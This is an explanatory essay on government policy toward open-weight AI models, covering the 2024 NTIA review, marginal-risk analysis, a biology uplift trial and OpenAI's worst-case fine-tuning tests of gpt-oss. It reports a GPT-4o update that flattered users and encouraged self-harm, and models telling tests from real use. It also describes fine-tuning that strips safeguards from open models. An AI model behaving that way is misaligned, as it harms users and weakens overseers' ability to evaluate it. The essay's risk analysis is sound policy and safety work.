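# Government Policy on Open-Weight AI Models and the Limits Set by Dangerous Capabilities

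## What an open-weight release is and what governments must decide

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone can download, run and alter. Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and public research institutes have all published such models, and businesses and laboratories in many countries now build on them. Governments have to decide how to treat these releases. The decision is easy for most models because they could do little harm. It is hard for the most capable models, which may be able to break into computer systems or help with work on dangerous pathogens, because criminals can use the same weights as legitimate researchers.

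### Weights and what a download allows

A language model is a large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers inside it. Training adjusts those numbers, example by example, until the function turns a question into a useful answer. The finished weights hold most of what the developer paid for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research written with guidance from over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying a model only requires downloading its weights.

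A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider sees each request and can refuse it, close the user's account or replace the model. Someone who has the weights can run the model on a machine they choose, without the developer seeing how they use it. They can also examine the model's internal calculations as it runs. They can change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further at a small fraction of the cost of building it, and then share the changed copy. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have used this to draw harmful behaviour out of models, but the provider still holds the model and can stop the service.

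Hardware limits how open-weight models can be used in practice. Small models run on a laptop or a phone. The largest need expensive equipment, though less than one might expect. Meta's newest open-weight model runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Serving thousands of customers with it would take much more hardware.

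### From closed to fully open

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models released with everything needed to rebuild them. Four arrangements are enough for most policy questions.

| Arrangement | What an outsider can do | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Use the model on the developer's or a partner's servers | Muse Wonder (Meta) |
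| Structured access | The same, subject to conditions such as identity checks, monitoring and limits on tasks | Mythos Preview (Anthropic), the nearest case |
| Open-weight | Download, run and alter the model | Muse Spark Open (Meta) |
| Fully open source | All of that, and study or repeat the training | K2 Horizon (IFM, Abu Dhabi) |

One company can appear in two rows. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder to itself, citing security and performance. Mythos Preview fits its row less neatly. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described it as a model deemed too dangerous for general release, which is the situation structured access is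 meant for.

People often call any downloadable model "open source", but developers usually release too little to justify the label. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, also defines open source AI. Under that definition, users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot lawfully share, provided they describe it in full. In an August 2026 analysis, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe the definition requires. The six K2 Horizon models came out in September with weights, data, code, methods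 and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*.

Some open-weight models carry licences that limit commercial use, and the House committees noted that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such terms bind companies that take legal advice, but they do little to restrain someone who already intends to break the law.

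### What a developer gives up

Three facts about open-weight releases drive the dispute over them, and the first is that nobody can recall a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI gave up that option when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which now draws over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Hugging Face could delete its copy, which would stop casual users but wouldn't affect the copies people have already downloaded. A developer that waits can still publish the weights later, but everyone who would have used the model in the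 meantime has to go without it.

The developer also cannot monitor how people use the model after an open release, so it may never learn that anyone misused it. A company that hosts its own model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and cut people off. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, counted this loss of visibility first among the misuse risks. Their view deserves some attention because several of them work at Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models itself.

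Finally, users can alter the model and its safeguards, meaning the measures that stop it from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a user who runs the model can leave them out. Others are refusals trained into the weights, which fine-tuning can undo. Casper and colleagues counted thousands of open-weight text models that people had fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident. A more durable defence is data exclusion, which leaves hazardous material out of training so that the model never learns it. Experiments with biological knowledge have had some success, though one attempt on gpt-oss did not work. Nobody yet knows how to remove an attacker's skills from a model while keeping a defender's.

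Sources differ on how difficult and expensive it is to alter an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues argued that fine-tuning and serving the largest models takes so much computing power and expertise that the danger lies mainly with well-resourced actors. The House committees put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Both can be right, because removing refusals is a short job, while running a very large model takes continuous computing power. But only one person has to remove the refusals. As Tse and colleagues pointed out, anyone can then download the stripped copy.

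Closed models do not guarantee protection against any of this. Bengio and colleagues reported that attackers still get around the safeguards of hosted models at a high rate. A thief who took a closed model's weights could also treat them like an open release, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. The difference is that a company with a hosted model can respond once it discovers a problem. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* fairly objects to judging weights alone, because risk depends on the whole system around a model, including its filters and its operator's rules. That is correct for a hospital that deploys an open model behind its own controls, but an attacker builds the surrounding system without controls.

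### What users and researchers gain

Lower cost is the clearest benefit of open weights. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, found that on 1 September 2026 the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a widely used capability index, at 60% of the price. It acknowledged that the gap resets with every round of releases. Users must also pay to run the models, even when the weights are free. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing as an obstacle, making it the most commonly named one.

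Privacy and independence matter to large firms as well as to hobbyists. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that it has paid Alibaba nothing. Customers' messages do not have to pass through Alibaba's computers, and Alibaba cannot switch off the copies Airbnb already has. Firms can still come to depend on a particular model, however. DoorDash, the delivery company, told congressional investigators that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months.

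Scientists who study how a model arrives at its answers need its weights, because they have to see its internal calculations and a hosted service seldom shows them. Casper and colleagues noted that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier, meaning the highest capability available at the time. With the weights, people can also fine-tune a model for languages that large companies neglect, and security teams can run it on their own machines while they deal with a break-in, without sending the details to a supplier. To repeat a training run, researchers also need the data and code.

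### When a capability counts as dangerous

Bengio and colleagues judged that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous". Tse and colleagues cited that judgment but left out the condition. Most of the argument depends on what counts as "capable enough to be dangerous", so the phrase needs a definition.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could materially help someone cause large-scale harm, chiefly through cyberattacks or through biological and chemical weapons. A model that repeats a textbook gives little material help to someone who could read the textbook. Researchers use uplift studies to measure how much a model helps, by comparing participants who attempt a task with the model to others who have only, for example, the internet. A related concept, marginal risk, is the risk a release adds beyond that posed by the tools people already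 have.

In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. The evidence is more direct for cyber operations. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits (working programs that take advantage of a software flaw) on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. That developer competes with Zhipu, which is a reason for caution about the comparison. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology separately identified the model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, but that finding does not establish whether it equals Mythos Preview.

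The timing fits other estimates. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. A government that sees a dangerous capability in a closed model should therefore expect it in an open-weight model within a year, and has roughly that long to repair the systems at risk.

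Testing an open-weight model also means testing what others could turn it into, because a refusal from the original version is weak evidence of how a modified version would behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for assessments of the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

### Training compute as a stand-in

Capability is hard to measure before a model exists, and lawmakers often want a number they can check early. The usual one is training compute, the total of arithmetic operations that training takes. A standard approximation is:

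training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, that it reads in training. The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes per token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) are needed when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when training works out how to correct it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical paper for a family of research models, uses the formula and credits it to Kaplan and colleagues (2020).

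Training a model with 32 billion parameters, all of them active, on 6 trillion tokens takes 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²), or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, operations. The same formula reproduces the European Commission's figure of 7.5 × 10²² for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

The word "active" matters because many large modern models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes any one token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open-Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives 816 billion parameters in total and 42 billion active. Using the total in the formula would overstate the compute by a factor of about nineteen. Compute also depends on the amount of training data. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists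 a Qwen model with only 8 billion parameters at 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the 32-billion-parameter example, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

Compute is at best a rough guide to danger. Much recent progress has come from techniques applied after the main training run, or from letting a model work longer on each answer. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can pass on abilities that someone else paid to develop. A model trained on biological data may be hazardous even with an amount of compute that would be unremarkable for a chatbot.

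### Four separate decisions

Governments face four separate choices about open-weight models, though public argument tends to treat them as a single choice between "open" and "closed". Evidence about one choice may have little bearing on another.

Governments must decide whether to promote open models, which means spending money or political effort so that more of them exist. The case for doing so rests on competition, cost and national influence. Hedlin argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority because otherwise the world will build on Chinese ones. The House committees also want a national initiative. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, their plan would offer American developers public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training.

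Governments must decide whether to forbid open models by law and whether to promote them. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* takes the libertarian position that government should neither restrict open models nor favour one type over another, which would permit open models without promoting them. The House committees' plan would promote American open models and prohibit Chinese ones in federal information systems and federal contracts. That prohibition covers only what the government uses, so it would not apply to Airbnb's servers. A wider ban could punish firms for using a foreign model, but it could not remove the weights from the internet.

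Governments must also decide whether to require testing before release. The argument for requiring it is that release is irreversible, and developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. However, Bengio and colleagues reported that such tests have become less reliable, partly because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. A national rule also may not reach a developer abroad. Neither objection shows that testing is useless, but both are reasons not to treat a pass as proof of safety. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes separating advanced open-weight models from the rest, which could limit the burden by exempting a student's small model from rules written for frontier models.

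The fourth decision is whether to pay for research inputs, such as computing time, datasets and training for scientists. It is the one people most often treat as part of the first decision, although a published model is only one possible output of research. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an American public-private programme, supplies such inputs. A government can fund them without deciding that every resulting model should go online, and a researcher may need only to study weights that someone else has already published.

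A legislator could therefore pay for university computing, leave most releases unrestricted, require tests of the few most capable models, and refuse to subsidise any company's release. Some of these decisions constrain each other. If a testing agency can block a release, permission to publish depends on the test. Otherwise, the test only informs the public about a model that the developer may publish anyway.

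## The 2024 US federal review and the test of added risk

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a study of models whose weights are widely available. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, carried out the study. NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, held two public events, and published the *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) on 30 July. The report concluded that the evidence did not justify either restricting open weights or ruling out restrictions. That conclusion depends on the idea of marginal risk.

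### Which models the review covered

The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", a term defined in its text (Federal Register, 2023). To qualify, a model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of raw data without labels supplied by people. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception.

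A model still counts as a dual-use foundation model even if its developer has added safeguards. This rule is sensible for open weights because users can remove the safeguards. NTIA cited an experiment in which researchers used fine-tuning to remove the safety features of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

The size condition became outdated as smaller models improved. NTIA's *Recommendations* notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B has too few parameters to qualify, yet it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B, which does qualify, on a number of benchmarks. Some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. The order's separate reporting rules used training compute, with an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The 32-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would use less than one-eightieth of the compute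 needed to reach the general threshold. Companies whose models exceeded it had to tell the government about their training, security and test results, but they could still publish the weights.

Read strictly, the definition may have covered almost no open model that existed in 2024. NTIA's *Public Safety*, the chapter on weapons and cyberattacks, found that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with such weapons than they could find on the internet. In effect, NTIA was deciding how to prepare for future models.

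### Restrict, monitor or promote

NTIA weighed three options, which NTIA's *Policy Approaches* lays out with arguments on each side.

The government could restrict the weights of certain classes of model by prohibiting publication, controlling exports, requiring a licence, or making developers widen access in stages while they watch for harm. NTIA said restrictions could keep models trained on biological data away from people who want weapons, and could stop rival countries from building on American work. Its arguments against restrictions included the loss of outside scrutiny and safety research, and the chance that talent and investment would move abroad. Restrictions would also achieve little if other countries that can build such models did not adopt them. A badly chosen threshold would miss known harms. One set at ten billion parameters, for example, would not cover the image models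 that people use to make child sexual abuse material, which are well below that size. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, but other legal scholars dispute this.

A monitoring policy would let developers publish model weights without restriction while the government built up the staff and knowledge to respond. NTIA valued the extra time and the prospect of narrower interventions later. It acknowledged that monitoring costs public money, burdens small companies, may expose trade secrets, and could use up a budget without reducing risk much.

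The government could also accept openness, or promote it through subsidies and procurement. This would put the least regulatory burden on developers and help small businesses and academics. NTIA objected that it would leave the government less able to anticipate risks, and that active promotion could increase them.

NTIA chose monitoring and recommended against restricting weights "at this time". The best argument for that choice is that a ban would definitely have had drawbacks, while nobody had yet demonstrated the harms it was meant to prevent. A ban would also have cut off the research that might demonstrate them. The counterargument is that waiting is risky too, because a release is irreversible. NTIA conceded that evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after developers had built or released the models in question.

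### Collecting evidence, setting thresholds and acting

NTIA's plan for monitoring had three steps. To collect evidence, agencies would encourage audits of leading models, and compel them where appropriate, fund outside research, and decide which models should be tested before release. For each risk, NTIA wanted the government to keep a file of early indicators, a threshold for each, and possible responses. Closed models would serve as one early indicator, since open models tend to acquire the same abilities later.

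To evaluate the evidence, agencies would compare the indicators with the thresholds and measure what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between when a capability first appears in a leading closed model and when it reaches an open one. The government would act once an indicator crossed a threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It could restrict the weights, but NTIA expected other measures would often work better, such as controls on physical materials or better defences for threatened systems.

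The weakest part of the plan is the short time between a closed model showing a new ability and open-weight models matching it. The UK AI Security Institute estimates this gap at only four to seven months for cyber capability. NTIA's own review took nine months from the signing of the order to publication, and it produced only recommendations. A government that starts its analysis when a closed model shows a new ability will probably finish too late, so it has to set the thresholds and prepare the responses in advance. NTIA also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks.

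The government has carried out part of the first step. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's assessment of Zhipu's model is the kind of evidence NTIA wanted. But agencies do not appear to have published the thresholds, and without them the plan gives agencies no way to tell when to act. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order behind this work on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which adds that a 2026 order contains some similar tasks. NTIA's recommendations were never binding, but the rescission ended the reporting duties that could have supplied some of the evidence.

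The closest the government came to restricting weights was an export rule. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which dealt mainly with advanced chips. It also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights. A company could therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to a data centre abroad but not to post them online. The rule makes more sense as protection against theft and quiet transfer than as a way to keep a capability from foreign rivals, because an export licence works by checking who receives a copy, and a public download has no list of recipients. The department announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before most of its requirements would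 have taken effect, and that July's AI Action Plan encouraged open models.

### Harm with the release and harm without it

Marginal risk is the difference between two forecasts:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. If a hypothetical release raised the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack from 2% to 2.5%, its marginal risk from that attack would be 0.5% of a billion dollars, or $5 million a year. The total expected harm from the attack would be $25 million a year, but $20 million of that would exist without the release. Marginal risk can also be negative, if defenders gain more from the model than attackers do.

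Estimates of added risk depend on what an open release is compared with. One comparison is with a world that lacks the release but still has search engines, closed models and older open models. Another is with a hosted release of the same model, which is often the developer's real alternative. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) warned in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that this second comparison requires checking how well hosted safeguards work, because a closed release may be less safe than it seems. NTIA less carefully described marginal risks as those "unique to" open models relative to existing technologies. Taken literally, that would exclude familiar dangers that open weights increase, such as fraud, even though marginal risk is meant to measure such increases.

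Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing a particular misuse, and worked through two examples as things stood in early 2024.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states search for flaws to attack | Individuals or online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
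| Assess the existing risk | Attackers already have free automated tools | Photo editors and face-swapping tools already make such images |
| Assess existing defences | Layered security, patching, rewards for reporting flaws | Takedowns by online platforms |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Many real incidents; fine-tuned models target specific people and need little skill |
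| Ask how easily society can defend itself | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | The models run on a phone, so containment fails; action against specialised versions and distribution is feasible |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools and invest in them | Better safeguards in future do nothing about models already released |

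Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images. Few people would have guessed that order from the size of the models, and a single verdict on "open models" is of little use when the risk varies this much between misuses. The framework also explains some of the disagreement in earlier research. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. One study might describe a threat in detail without examining what attackers could already do, while another might leave out the defences.

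"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" notes that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. Such a study fails to show an increase in risk, but it doesn't show that there is none. People who favour open release tend to put the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, while people worried about catastrophe put it on whoever wants to publish. The paper's framework cannot settle which of them is right. Some of the paper's authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, though many were academics with no such tie.

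The cyber column is already out of date, given the 2026 report that Zhipu's model can build exploits on its own. The report concerns a capability in a test rather than a successful attack, so it does not by itself overturn the finding about evidence. It does make the assumption in the last row less certain, because defenders have to find and repair flaws before attackers with the same model find them. Anyone citing the 2024 judgment of "low" should also give its date.

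Kapoor and colleagues also noted that their framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and covers only threats that someone has thought of. Developers also apply the test unevenly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI compared it with existing open models on biological troubleshooting and found that they performed comparably. But Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

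### What a laboratory trial measured

Most evidence on biological risk comes from written tests, and a model that scores well on them may not help anyone at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how access to language models affected people's laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet, but with language models blocked. Staff gave safety training and stated the objectives, but supplied no protocols and did not say which materials to use.

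The main outcome was whether participants completed three tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing particles of a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%).

This gives an estimate of one component of marginal risk, the change in a novice's chance of success. The estimate is 5.2 − 6.6, or −1.4 percentage points. Two more completions in the group that had the models would have reversed the sign, so the result does not show that the models held people back. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial cannot exclude the possibility that models would raise a completion rate of 6.6% to about 17%.

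The trial was too small because the tasks proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. Using the rate they observed in the internet group, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of no significant difference is therefore weak.

The partial results suggest that the language models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with language models also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4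 times the internet-only rate, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which they interpreted as a modest benefit. In DNA assembly, the language models frequently gave people wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

The trial is better evidence about novices using mid-2025 models than about any particular release. Nearly everyone in the internet group worked without a language model (four of the 76 reported occasional use of AI tools), so the trial compared access to language models with almost no use of them. A new open-weight model may add less, because many models are already available. The participants used hosted models, but the safety classifiers (screening programs) were switched off, which makes the set-up somewhat closer to an open model without its filters. They did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.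 A trained biologist might gain more, because they could spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues warned against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and models have improved since. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was among the funders and had a seat on the advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

A full estimate of marginal risk would also require the number of people who would try to make a weapon and the harm a successful attempt would cause, which no laboratory trial can supply. A policymaker can fairly cite this trial against the claim that mid-2025 models had made virus production easy for beginners, but it is poor support for publishing a more capable model in 2026.

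### When small additions accumulate

Critics of marginal risk worry most about the combined effect of successive releases. Bengio and colleagues warned in the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial total even when each one looks acceptable. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), compared this to the boiling frog, which supposedly stays in the pot because the water warms so slowly.

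Suppose, for example, that expected harm from some kind of misuse is 100 units a year. Each new open model adds 4 units, and a regulator blocks any release that adds more than 5 to the level left by the previous one. Every model passes, so after 25 releases expected harm has reached 200, even though the regulator applied the rule correctly each time. If the limit is instead a percentage and each release adds 4% to the current level, expected harm reaches about 267.

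The algebra is short. Write R₀ for the risk before the first release and Rₙ for the risk after the last. The separate additions sum to the total change:

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

Limiting each bracket does not limit their sum, because more brackets can always be added. To control the total, a regulator has to compare the risk after every release with R₀, the risk at a fixed starting date, and set a ceiling on the difference. With a ceiling of 20 units in the example, five releases pass and the sixth does not. If better defences then reduce expected harm by 10 units, two more releases can pass.

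Comparing a new open model with the best closed model, rather than with the last open one, does not solve the problem. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed the closed frontier. That is a reasonable way to ration testing, but the closed frontier also moves, so open models that stay just behind it can become much more dangerous from year to year without ever receiving that testing.

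Two developers can also each justify publishing a model by assuming that the other will publish. Suppose either of two equally capable models would raise expected harm from 100 to 140, and the second would add nothing further. Each developer then calculates a marginal risk of zero, both publish, and expected harm rises by 40 without appearing in either assessment. Measuring from the fixed starting point at least captures the rise, and a regulator can then consider the two releases together.

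A fixed baseline has its own problems. The sixth developer in the example can complain that its model adds no more risk than each of the five that passed. R₀ may also be hard to measure, since NTIA called it "extremely difficult" to quantify marginal risks and benefits even for a model whose performance one could predict perfectly. A more practical approach would be to fix the comparison group in an experiment. Researchers could repeat the trial by Hong and colleagues with each generation of models, always comparing the results with those of people who have the internet but no language model. If completion rose from 6% to 8%, then 10%, then 12%, a comparison with the previous generation would show a rise of two points each time, while a comparison with the fixed group would show the full six. Such a series could have supplied one of the thresholds that NTIA wanted. It would cover only one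 threat, however, and eight-week trials may be too slow to keep up with new releases.

Even with a good fixed baseline, a government would still need the ordinary marginal comparison to judge whether blocking a particular model would reduce the total risk. The ceiling shows only whether that total has become unacceptable. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of computers, blocking another would reduce the risk very little, and the government would do better to put its effort into patching software, screening synthetic DNA orders, and other defences that work whichever model an attacker has downloaded.

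## OpenAI's gpt-oss and how developers decide whether to publish weights

OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. No American law required the models to pass any tests, so the company applied its own rules and published the results. The results cover how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become if someone altered it, a question that developers of open models had mostly not examined.

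### Why OpenAI tested an altered model

Developers of earlier open models usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these figures describe only the released model, which an attacker can alter. In their tests, the released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form questions about making biological threats because it refused to answer, while an altered version scored above the human experts.

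Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI made deliberately dangerous versions of gpt-oss-120b and kept them private. One version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They trained two others further to be as capable as possible, one in biology and one in cybersecurity. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. This is a demanding standard, because removing refusals alone costs far less.

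OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for severe risks. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, one of its hosted products, as High in biology only weeks earlier. The framework also covers AI that speeds up AI research, but the researchers did not train a version of gpt-oss for that because the model was far from the High level in that category.

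OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss with both closed and open models. The closed model was OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High capability level, and this comparison helped to show whether gpt-oss was dangerous in absolute terms. For biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get from a hosted model by evading its safeguards. They estimated marginal risk by comparing gpt-oss with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

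### What the biology tests found

OpenAI ran four main biology tests. The expert scores below come partly from its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document released with the models.

| Test | Strengthened gpt-oss and human experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the stages of making a biological threat | Above the expert score of about 20% | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
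| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that people usually gain by experience | Above 63% (a strong individual expert), below 80% (the experts' most common answers) | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Below the median expert's 42% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Below 36.4% (a strong individual expert) | Worse | Better than all three, by a statistically significant margin |

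The model knew a great deal about biology but was poor at working out why an experiment had failed. A novice would probably need help with that, so the weakness counts in favour of release. The results on the experience questions are less reassuring. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that the best open and closed models scored within five points of the estimate for human experts. No conclusion should be drawn from the model's one-point lead over o3, because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, and o3 scored higher than the release version in the model card.

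SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the strengthened gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 when both could search the web. SecureBio did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after it had finished testing.

The comparison with the Chinese open models was uneven. Wallace and colleagues gave only gpt-oss the extra training, and the Chinese models also worked without web search in the main tests. That probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead and so its marginal risk. It also means the tests understated what an attacker could already do with a strengthened Chinese model.

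### What the cyber tests found

The main cyber test used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. Wallace and colleagues trained the cyber version on 264 easier challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. After this training, the model scored within the margin of error of the original and, by the model card's figures, three points below o3. The researchers also set up five simulated networks in which a model had to carry out a full attack. No model, including o3, completed an attack unaided.

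Attackers can try more than once, so OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeded. To estimate what more attempts would achieve, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results:

share of challenges solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α describes how far the attempts differ from each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, and extra attempts help less. For example, if p is 10%, solving 75% of the challenges takes 14 attempts when α is 1 but about 173 when α is 0.5.

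According to the fitted curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. Wallace and colleagues pointed out that whether this many attempts is practical depends on the attacker. Someone searching public code for flaws on a private machine can tolerate hundreds of failures, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's live network probably cannot.

Most of the failures had little to do with cybersecurity. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches. This explains why specialised training added so little, but it also suggests that the result will soon be out of date, because better general-purpose tools could correct these faults without anyone trying to build a hacking model.

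### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the strengthened versions did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. The company also decided that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss.

The comparison with other open models came to favour release more strongly while the review was under way. SecureBio had found the strengthened gpt-oss generally ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, then the most capable open model available for comparison. Alibaba then published Qwen3 Thinking, and Moonshot published Kimi K2. OpenAI ran its own follow-up tests, found the new models competitive with gpt-oss, and counted this in favour of release. The new models had slightly raised the existing level of risk without making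 gpt-oss any safer. Wallace and colleagues recognised that such small increases can accumulate, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

The best argument for OpenAI's decision to publish the gpt-oss weights is that it set a fixed risk threshold as well as comparing the model with Kimi K2. It tested a version that a capable attacker might build and found that version below the threshold. The comparison alone would have revealed much less.

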